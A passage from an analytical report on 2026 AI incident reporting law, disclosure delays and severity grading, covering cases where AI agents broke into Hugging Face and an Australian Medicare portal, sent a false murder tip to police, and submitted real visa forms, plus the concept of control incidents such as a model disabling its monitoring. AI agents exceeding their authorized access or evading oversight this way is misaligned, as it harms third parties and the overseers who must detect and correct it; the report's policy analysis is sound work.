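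The five-year retention period in New York's law covers only information that a developer removes from a document it has to publish (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026). California and Illinois have the same rule. The sections on incident reporting set no retention period for the logs behind a report. An investigator who wants to check a three-sentence statement a year later may therefore have nothing to check it against, unless another law required the developer to keep the evidence.

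### The federal position

No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models if it hasn't caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried on 16 September 2026. Some older laws cover particular consequences. Listed companies must tell investors about material cyberattacks, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misleads customers about the safety of its products.

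These laws leave out many events that happen during testing. If a developer discovers that a model tried to disable its monitoring, but nobody lost data or money, the developer may have no clear duty to tell the public.

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October cover such events, but they are voluntary. Their definition of a control incident includes actions that break implicit limits as well as explicit ones, so an action can count even if the operator never wrote a rule against it. The AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. National Law Review lists examples from the document that need not involve hacking, such as moving physical equipment in unauthorized ways, contacting outsiders, or making unauthorized payments.

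Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. In the clinic case, the agent could therefore have caused a control incident as soon as it got past the filter, before it reached the clinic. If the agent had come close to getting past the filter but failed, the event could still have counted as a "control near-miss".

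Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Developers should notify affected parties and meet their legal duties, which may include reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should also share lessons with other companies that supplied the model, the testing or the computers. Voluntary reports about control incidents and near misses go to specialist centers at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. The practices set no deadline for telling the public.

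A company that follows this advice may create evidence against itself. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show plaintiffs or prosecutors what engineers knew and when. The October practices don't mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. National Law Review therefore recommends that companies run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible for the company, but it could make the report less useful to anyone else.

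In October, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. No general federal reporting law supports this demand. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. As Hoefer described it on 3 November, the plan was still only for reporting to the government, with no stated role for the public.

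Congress could make such a demand legally binding. One bill that CNA describes would require developers to report dangerous conduct by a model, such as trying to escape human supervision. The bill's sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The FRONTIER Act, which RadarFirst attributes to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also covers reporting of serious incidents.

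A federal law could also remove the state duties. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress copy the three state laws into federal law and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on incident reporting, transparency and audits. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the draft it examined doesn't tie the override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the states still couldn't enforce their own. The post suggests a one-sentence fix that would make the override depend on the federal duties surviving.

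### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI's main complaint is that current laws don't reliably bring incidents to light. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other.

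GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover some of these internal incidents, since their forms ask about internal use, but only those that meet the high threshold for a critical safety incident. GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. To give investigators evidence, it wants the law to specify which data developers must keep and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it. Finally, it recommends that developers be required to plan repairs, that authorities check that they carry them out, and that the lessons be shared with the whole industry.

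GovAI also proposes trying out a "safe harbor", a promise of some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The FAA offers pilots a similar bargain. None of GovAI's seven recommendations includes making individual incident reports public.

In May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the case for narrower reporting duties. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting...* (2026) argues that if a law defines incidents too broadly, officials will struggle to find the serious cases among the trivial ones. It also argues that if the wording is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable. The Forum would therefore handle near misses mainly through voluntary exchanges of information.

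The companies would have to carry out any wider duties, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the worry about the number of reports is reasonable. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, 10 of 122 runs involved unauthorized actions. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests would have about 820 events to consider. The exercise had some safeguards off, so ordinary testing might produce far fewer. Still, an office with a small staff couldn't investigate hundreds of reports from every developer.

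An AI law could let developers combine minor near misses in one summary with a count, as the FDA allows for device malfunctions, and require a full report only for unusual or dangerous ones. The regulator wouldn't have to investigate every near miss.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less if talking to each other can trigger a legal duty to report. Denmark's experience with air traffic controllers suggests that such a duty need not stop people from sharing information if it comes with confidentiality and protection from punishment. The American state laws include the duty and much of the confidentiality, but their reporting sections don't protect developers from punishment for mistakes they admit.

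The disagreement over deadlines is smaller. The Forum objects to short deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause of an incident. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, but they ask only for basic facts and let the developer amend the report. The EU Code calls for a root cause but gives developers until 60 days after they resolve the incident to complete the analysis.

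## How long did the public wait to learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

The public waits first for the developer to notice an incident, and then for somebody to publish it. Reporting deadlines such as New York's 72 hours start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and a publication deadline can shorten only the second wait. The first wait was longer in four of the five cases below, and the detection date in the fifth is unknown.

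### What happened

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. They reached the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

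Three weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts that a minister released on 23 November. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

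In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, gives the month but not the day, and doesn't name the companies or describe any damage.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model claimed to remember someone near the scene. The site flagged the message as spam, so no investigator received it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

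In another test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one instead. The US State Department received 20 visa applications this way. All were incomplete and the department processed none of them, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

### The dates

All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

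| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party learned of it | Government learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | Unknown | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June in Australia, 18 June in the US | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | Same email. Prime minister's office: 19 September | 23 September |
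| Google and three companies | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About September |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Same notice. White House: 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic and the State Department | One form in May, 19 in August (year disputed: 2025 or 2026) | Late September, day unknown | 8 October | Same notice. White House: 9 October | 9 or 10 October |

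The intervals for Hugging Face run from the first day of the attack.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Detection to publication | Event to publication | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Unknown | 1 day | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's part | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 42 days | 96 or 97 days | Australia's prime minister |
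| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 4 months | Unclear |
| Philadelphia | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days | 83 days | The police |
| Visa form, May | 4 to 5 months | 8 to 17 days | 9 to 19 days | 4 to 5 months | A newspaper |
| Visa forms, August | 3 to 9 weeks, or about 13 months if 2025 | 8 to 17 days | 9 to 19 days | 6 to 10 weeks, or 13 to 14 months if 2025 | A newspaper |

Sources disagree about the year of the 19 visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from an opinion site, dates them to August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which relies on foreign press reports, dates them to August 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts, the logs of what its models did, in July 2026. If the later date is right, one of its models was still submitting real government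 forms a month after the review began.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach. In Australian time, its agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, and the email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The usual figure of 84 days, which appears in TechRadar and in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to the Australian date of the email.

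The Google figure is the least certain because it rests on TechRadar's remark that Google took roughly four months to "confirm" the breach. "Confirm" may mean that someone else raised it first.

### Slow detection

Even if Anthropic had disclosed the false tip on the day it found it, the public would still have waited 72 days to learn of it, instead of 83.

Anthropic disclosed another case much faster once it knew of it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and told the organisations on 27 July, according to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*. The public heard within a week of detection, but the tests dated back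 as far as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic had checked for such incidents only because OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune (2026).

That first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth breach, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant.

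What a developer looks for first also affects when it finds an incident. Anthropic searched for incidents as severe as the break-ins before it searched for milder ones, such as unwanted form submissions. That order may explain part of the 72 days in the Philadelphia case. It is sensible if a company expects severe incidents to need the fastest response.

The detection dates come from the developers. On 10 August, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone at the company or its testing partner had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic's response didn't address the question, and the office asked it again in a later letter. If someone had noticed earlier, some of the apparent delay in detection would actually be a delay in disclosure. When a disclosure deadline starts at detection, companies have a reason to give a later detection date,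 so an investigator would need internal messages to check the date.

When detection is slow, the affected party can also lose its evidence. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and was still checking its logs on day 91. With a 90-day limit, it would have lost the entries it most needed before it finished checking. The companies that Gemini reached in May would have lost theirs before Google confirmed the incident, unless they had heard privately first.

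### Slow disclosure

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, but waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It then sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived.

The Australian government accounts for the rest of the delay. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. It told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports. OpenAI was therefore responsible for about two thirds of the time between detection and publication.

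Some officials wanted control over the announcement. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The portal had already been offline for three days, which weakens the security argument for waiting, although technicians were still working on flaws in its code.

If a law had required publication within 15 days of detection, the public would have learned of the Medicare breach by 27 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did but still 69 days after the event. The law would not have sped up disclosure in Philadelphia, where the police published 11 days after Anthropic found the tip. A deadline for notifying affected parties could have helped more with the Medicare breach, because Services Australia could have closed the portal in August.

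### Complaints and replies

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government and called the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". In a later account, which Bot Mutiny quotes indirectly, OpenAI says it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed report, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

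OpenAI also set itself deadlines. In an email of 18 September, an Australian ministerial aide cited news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. These limits don't cover the time before anyone at OpenAI notices an incident, or incidents that need more than a minor investigation.

Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. The police also wanted stronger safeguards, which is the more useful demand when most of the delay comes from detection. Anthropic replied that this and the other cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly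 murder*. Anthropic ended the automated test that sent the tip and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

The White House took a harder line than the State Department, whose spokesman had said only that nothing was processed. Its Super Intelligence Force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It demanded full transparency with the affected parties and the public, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. It didn't say when a report would count as late or what the penalty would be.

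### Who spoke first

In all four cases where the first source is known, someone other than the developer disclosed the incident first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI disclosed its own role. According to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Philadelphia's police issued a press release on the morning of 9 October. Anthropic published its report late that evening. The New York Times was first to report the visa applications, according to NDTV Profit.

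Anthropic's report covered both of its cases but left out the names of the outside organisations because some of them asked it to. Affected parties can therefore limit what the public learns as well as add to it. Without information from the newspaper and the State Department, readers of the report would have known only that a model had submitted a real government form somewhere.

Developers are sometimes the first to disclose an incident publicly, as Anthropic was with the three break-ins in July. But in the Philadelphia and State Department cases, the affected parties could speak only because Anthropic had told them what happened. Until then, the police had a message in a spam folder and no reason to think an AI had written it.

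### The missing cases

These five cases are not a fair sample of what AI agents did in 2026. Most of the known incidents come from a few developers that searched their own records, so a company that searches thoroughly can look worse than one that doesn't search at all. Outsiders also catch some incidents. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an AI expert suspects leading companies have had other incidents that nobody has detected or disclosed. The January breach that Anthropic's first review missed makes this plausible, though he can't know it.

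There is no agreed total. Writing in TechRadar, a Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the real number at over 80 "by my own tally". The article doesn't list the 80 or explain how he counted them, which matters because the visa applications, for example, could count as one incident, two or twenty.

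The missing cases probably also make the typical wait look shorter than it is. Any list made by the end of November 2026 can include an incident from mid-July only if the developer found it within about four and a half months. A July incident that takes a year to find will not appear until 2027, when it will raise the average wait for the incidents of 2026.

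## Why is it hard to grade the severity of a new kind of harm?

Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low impact, but the prime minister considered it serious enough to announce himself. Under a tiered disclosure rule, that low rating could have kept the breach secret. Tiers work only if different people usually put the same event in the same tier. Nuclear regulators and software engineers have had useful severity scales for years, although people disagree about ratings on both scales more than you would expect from the neat numbering.

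### The nuclear scale

In 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together to develop the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), drawing on scales that France and Japan already used. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

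| Level | Name | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | Events without safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards only |
| 2 | Incident | Worse failures of safeguards, or minor actual consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | The same, and the highest level for an event with no actual consequences |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | For example, one death from radiation |
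| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | For example, Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Consequences between those of Levels 5 and 7 |
| 7 | Major accident | For example, Chernobyl, 1986 |

Raters grade an event on three criteria and use the highest of the three grades:

- its effect on people and the environment
- damage to the barriers and controls that contain radioactive material at a large site
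- "defence in depth", meaning how badly the layers of protection against an accident failed

For large accidents, the first criterion depends on how much radioactive material escaped, because a quick evacuation can keep people's doses low even after a severe accident. To compare releases of different materials, raters convert each one into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. AI incidents have no common unit like this, so nobody knows how many leaked medical records are as bad as one false arrest.

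The defence-in-depth criterion covers events in which safeguards failed but nobody got hurt. At a research reactor, a rater would take these steps:

1. Identify the worst accident that could have happened if every safeguard had failed.
2. Count the independent layers of protection that still worked.
3. Look up the basic grade in a table that combines the two.
4. Consider adding one level if a single fault disabled several safeguards, or if procedures or the site's safety culture were poor.

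The result can't exceed Level 3, and it can reach Level 3 only if a complete failure could have caused an accident at Level 5 or above. The IAEA includes these events because most equipment and procedural failures do no harm. If the scale counted only actual consequences, nearly everything would be at Level 0, and a trivial fault would get the same rating as a narrow escape.

Fukushima shows how far an early grade can be from the final one. Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident at Level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. It raised the rating to Level 5 on 18 March and Level 7 on 12 April. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, and by April the regulator had a better estimate of the amount released. The IAEA allows provisional ratings for this reason. But under its manual, a provisional rating should reflect only what has happened so far, even if a large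 release is still possible, so early ratings of a worsening accident will tend to be too low.

The scale also doesn't distinguish between the most severe accidents. That April, the regulator estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. A tenfold difference normally puts accidents one level apart, but both are rated Level 7 because that is the highest level. The geophysicist David Smythe, who proposed an open-ended scale in 2011, raised this objection among others.

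The IAEA also warns against using INES to compare the safety of companies or countries, and the scale doesn't cover deliberate attacks. It isn't meant to determine which events a company must report, but severity tiers in an AI disclosure law would have to do that.

### Scoring software flaws

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which software flaws to fix first. In version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions. Four are about how an attacker could use the flaw, for example whether the attack works over the internet and whether the victim has to do anything. One is about whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component's security boundary. The other three are about damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the affected system. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands, from none to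 critical.

Suppose a flaw lets an attacker hide code in a web page, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits. The attack is easy, works remotely, exposes and alters a little data, and doesn't take the system down. People scoring its severity still have to decide whether visiting the page counts as an action by the victim, and whether the damage crosses a security boundary.

| | Damage stays within the boundary | Damage crosses the boundary |
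|---|---|---|
| Visiting counts as an action | 5.4, medium | 6.1, medium |
| Visiting doesn't count | 6.5, medium | 7.2, high |

The official CVSS examples support the 6.1, but many practitioners would answer differently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of flaw. For a flaw like this one, 58 percent said visiting the page counted as an action, and about 40 percent said the damage crossed a boundary. One participant compared asking ten people the boundary question to tossing ten coins.

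People also disagreed with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent put at least one in a different severity band. The flaw in the study most like a near miss or hazard in AI was a missing safeguard, which does no damage by itself. It had the least consistent scores, and 15 of the 27 people who scored it twice changed its severity.

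The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, but only 11 of the 196 had taken the official course for version 3.1, and about 30 percent had never read the documentation. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. People who correctly answered questions about the official guidance were more accurate, so training might help if it made people learn the guidance. But training wouldn't stop scorers from choosing ratings to reach a score they already had in mind, as one participant did by choosing "physical" access for a flaw to get the low score that seemed right to them.

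Most participants still found CVSS useful. A security team loses little by fixing a medium-severity flaw before a high-severity one if the two are nearly equal. Grading errors would matter more under a disclosure law that required high-severity events to be published and medium-severity ones to be kept secret.

### Scales for AI incidents

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes incidents from hazards and grades both in words instead of numbers. An incident can be ordinary, serious or a disaster, and a hazard can be ordinary or serious, but somebody still has to decide what "serious" means.

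*Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts with what counts as harm and leaves severity and spread to later versions of its framework. An early severity scale in the AI Incident Database groups actual harm with near misses. An event is "moderate" if it injured people or nearly did, so a robot that breaks a worker's arm gets the same grade as one that just misses. The database lists 16 incidents as unclear or unknown on this scale and 18 as moderate or severe.

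MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a large language model to read reports of incidents from that database and rate each incident on 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm. Each type is rated on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT claims the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but hasn't yet published the article that supports this. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't tell small harm from none.

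An export of the MIT data has 30 ratings for each incident, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses the export, treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Averaging an incident's ratings therefore wouldn't give a meaningful overall grade.

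Even when a scale defines its levels with numbers, the same level can mean very different things for different types of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines Level 4 physical harm as mass casualties, with up to 1 million deaths, and Level 4 property damage as $100 million to $10 billion. If the upper limits were equally bad, each life would be worth $10,000. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which implies about $20 million per victim, 2,000 times as much. A rule that uses such a scale treats the two harms alike, even though neither figure is meant as a price for a life.

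The two scales also differ on property damage. An incident that destroyed $200 million of property would be Level 4 out of 5 in the expert survey but far below California's threshold.

### How well do raters agree?

Recent studies suggest that how well coders agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), researchers sorted 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked a random 150 for agreement. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on which incidents to flag as a worst case.

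*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People judging whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles averaged 0.56 with each other, and a language model averaged 0.69 with them. There were too few pairs of raters to show that the model was as good as a person, but matching the agreement between two experts may be a fairly low standard.

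Mental health experts did much worse. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three of them rated the severity of the potential harm from an AI system's responses, and only about 19 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error. The experts had different views about what an AI system should do for a distressed person, so a clearer rating form might not have helped much.

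Language models may also grade more harshly than people at the top of a scale. *One note in three* (2026) compared the grades that two models, working together, and a physician gave to 20 facts from a study of AI systems that write medical notes. The models graded seven facts as critical, and the physician agreed on only three. The test was very small, and the physician was one of the study's authors and wrote the grading rules. Still, a similar bias in a register of AI incidents could fill its top tier with moderate ones.

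The best result comes from a narrow technical task. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people answered detailed questions about threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. A formula converted their answers into severity bands, which matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. CVSS also turns detailed answers into a band, so the method alone can't explain the better result. These raters first completed two practice examples, and they assessed written threats rather than incidents still under investigation. An authority could easily give its raters practice examples, but it couldn't ensure that all the facts were known when they graded an incident.

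### No past cases

The designers of the INES nuclear event scale could place Chernobyl at the top and check that lesser accidents ranked well below it. AI has no agreed worst case, so designers of AI incident scales have to decide for themselves how much more severe each level is than the one below.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses six levels. Before rounding, the upper limits of the second to sixth levels are 34, 55, 89, 144 and 233 times the limit of the level below. These multipliers are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two. The steps in INES are only about tenfold. The paper's reason for such large steps is that AI harms can spread through society at very different scales. That may be right, but there is no record of past AI disasters to test it against.

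### Harm that nearly happened

Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment. Investigators estimate that an event like this has a 90 percent chance of doing no harm, a 9 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm, and a 1 percent chance of doing 1,000. Its expected harm, the average over many such events, is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.9 units.

The rarest outcome contributes 10 of the 10.9 units of expected harm, or about 92 percent. The most likely outcome is no harm. If the lowest tier covers harm below 1 unit and the highest starts at 100, the event falls in the lowest tier if graded by its most likely harm, the middle tier if graded by its expected harm, and the highest tier if graded by its worst case.

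Grading by expected harm seems like a sensible compromise, but it relies mostly on the least certain number. If the chance of the worst outcome is really 0.1 percent, expected harm falls to 1.9 units. If it is 2 percent, expected harm rises to 20.9. (In both cases the chance of no harm makes up the difference.)

Graders won't soon learn from experience how severe a new kind of harm can be. If each of the roughly 30 disclosed incidents counted in TechRadar had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 74 percent chance that none did. About 300 incidents would have to pass without a catastrophe before the 1 percent estimate looked doubtful.

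MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm rather than choose one level, which makes a small chance of disaster visible. But the experts were forecasting broad risks over five years. It would be harder to produce such a forecast within a few days for a single escaped agent.

The gap between actual and possible harm also appears in real cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests ten incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. It caused harm at Level 2 or 3 out of 5, but the harm could have reached Level 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the database.

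### Harm in small pieces

Many AI harms are small for each person but affect huge numbers of people. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. They suggest that a single image might be at Level 2 or 3, while millions of them together reach Level 4 or 5. But the case got a lower grade when they compared it with numerical descriptions of each level. It reached Level 3 in several categories and Level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to add up the Level 3 harms.

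Grading depends on what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combines records from several databases, treats one continuous episode as a single incident and keeps records apart when it is unclear whether they belong together. A mistaken merger would erase an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This is sensible for counting, but in grading it could turn one severe incident into hundreds of minor ones. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU rules require financial firms to assess related computer failures together if they share a root cause.

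Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of a possible mental health emergency, such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), another incident collection defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event", so a slow increase in such cases might not qualify. The MIT tracker also leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

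Psychological harm is also hard to grade on scales based on deaths and financial losses. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that existing scales lack adequate categories for psychological harm and manipulation. They also have no practical way to adjust a grade when the victims are especially vulnerable. A manipulative message that does little harm to most adults could be dangerous for a suicidal teenager.

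### What does "significant" mean?

An AI agent's uninstructed action counts as a control incident under the October federal practices only if it is "significant". National Law Review explains how the agencies define "uninstructed" but gives no definition of "significant". One developer might consider any unauthorised contact with an outside system significant, while another might count only actions that cause damage. The practices recommend that developers prepare a method for scoring severity, but if each company chooses its own, their grades won't be comparable.

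Numerical thresholds solve part of this problem. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's thresholds for financial firms, which include effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, and disruptions longer than 24 hours. A company can check these from its own records. A developer has more trouble checking for "serious harm to a person's health" because it usually can't see what happened to the person.

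The people who use a definition also have to know what it says. CVSS defines "availability" as the operation of the affected component, excluding the availability of its data. In the study by Wunder and colleagues, 57 percent of scorers got this wrong.

### Facts that arrive too late

New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours. In the clinic case, nobody found the missed scan until day 40, so any grade in the first report would have been wrong through no fault of the developer.

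Even a long investigation may not answer the main question. In the Medicare breach, there is no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, but this is reassuring only if the logs are complete, and a severity grade alone doesn't show whether they are.

### Three incidents on six scales

The table applies six methods to the Medicare breach, the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, and an agent's attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project during a UK government test. No official body issued these grades. The nuclear-style row uses only the nuclear scale's idea of grading failed safeguards from 0 to 3.

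| Method | Medicare breach | False murder tip | Open-source attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm, on MIT's five levels | Negligible or one level higher | Negligible | Negligible |
| Actual or near harm, on the early AI Incident Database scale | Moderate or severe | Minor or moderate | Moderate or severe |
| California's reporting threshold | Probably below it | Below it | Probably below it |
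| Nuclear-style grade for failed safeguards | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Escalate or alert | Alert or discard | Alert |
| Federal definition of a control incident | Probably yes | Depends on "significant" | Probably yes |

The three incidents differ little in actual harm. In the Medicare case the agent read internal files, in Philadelphia the police website marked the tip as spam, and in the UK test a volunteer refused the code. A rule based on actual harm would put all three in its lowest tiers, and California's threshold probably excludes them.

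The methods that consider possible harm do separate them, but nearly every grade becomes a range. The open-source attempt could be moderate if only a few hobbyists used the project and severe if thousands of companies relied on it. A rater could also reasonably lower the grade because the testers had deliberately turned off some safeguards, so those safeguards hadn't failed.

The criteria of Gomez and colleagues require immediate escalation of the Medicare breach if the developer lost control of the system. OpenAI didn't know for weeks what its agent had done, which sounds like a loss of control, but if its staff could have stopped the agent at any moment, they might say they never lost control. The possible harm from the false tip depends on whether a detective would have believed it and investigated an innocent person.

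### Provisional grades with a review date

A provisional grade lets an authority act on early facts and correct the grade later, as Japan's regulator did after Fukushima. The IAEA recommends issuing a final rating "at a later date" and explaining any changes, but its general guidance sets no deadline. An AI rule could require reviews after 30 and 180 days.

This works only partly in the clinic case. The review on day 30 would confirm the lowest grade, because nobody would know about the missed scan for another ten days. The grade would then not be corrected until day 180, unless the clinic could trigger an earlier review. A good rule would need both fixed review dates and a way for affected parties to reopen the grade.

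Fixed review dates matter because without them there might be no request for a review. If a low first grade keeps an incident secret, outsiders won't know there is anything to challenge, and the developer has little reason to ask for a higher grade. Reviews also can't recover lost evidence. When evidence is missing, the authority could leave the grade provisional and state which facts remain unknown.

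### Separate grades for harm and failed safeguards

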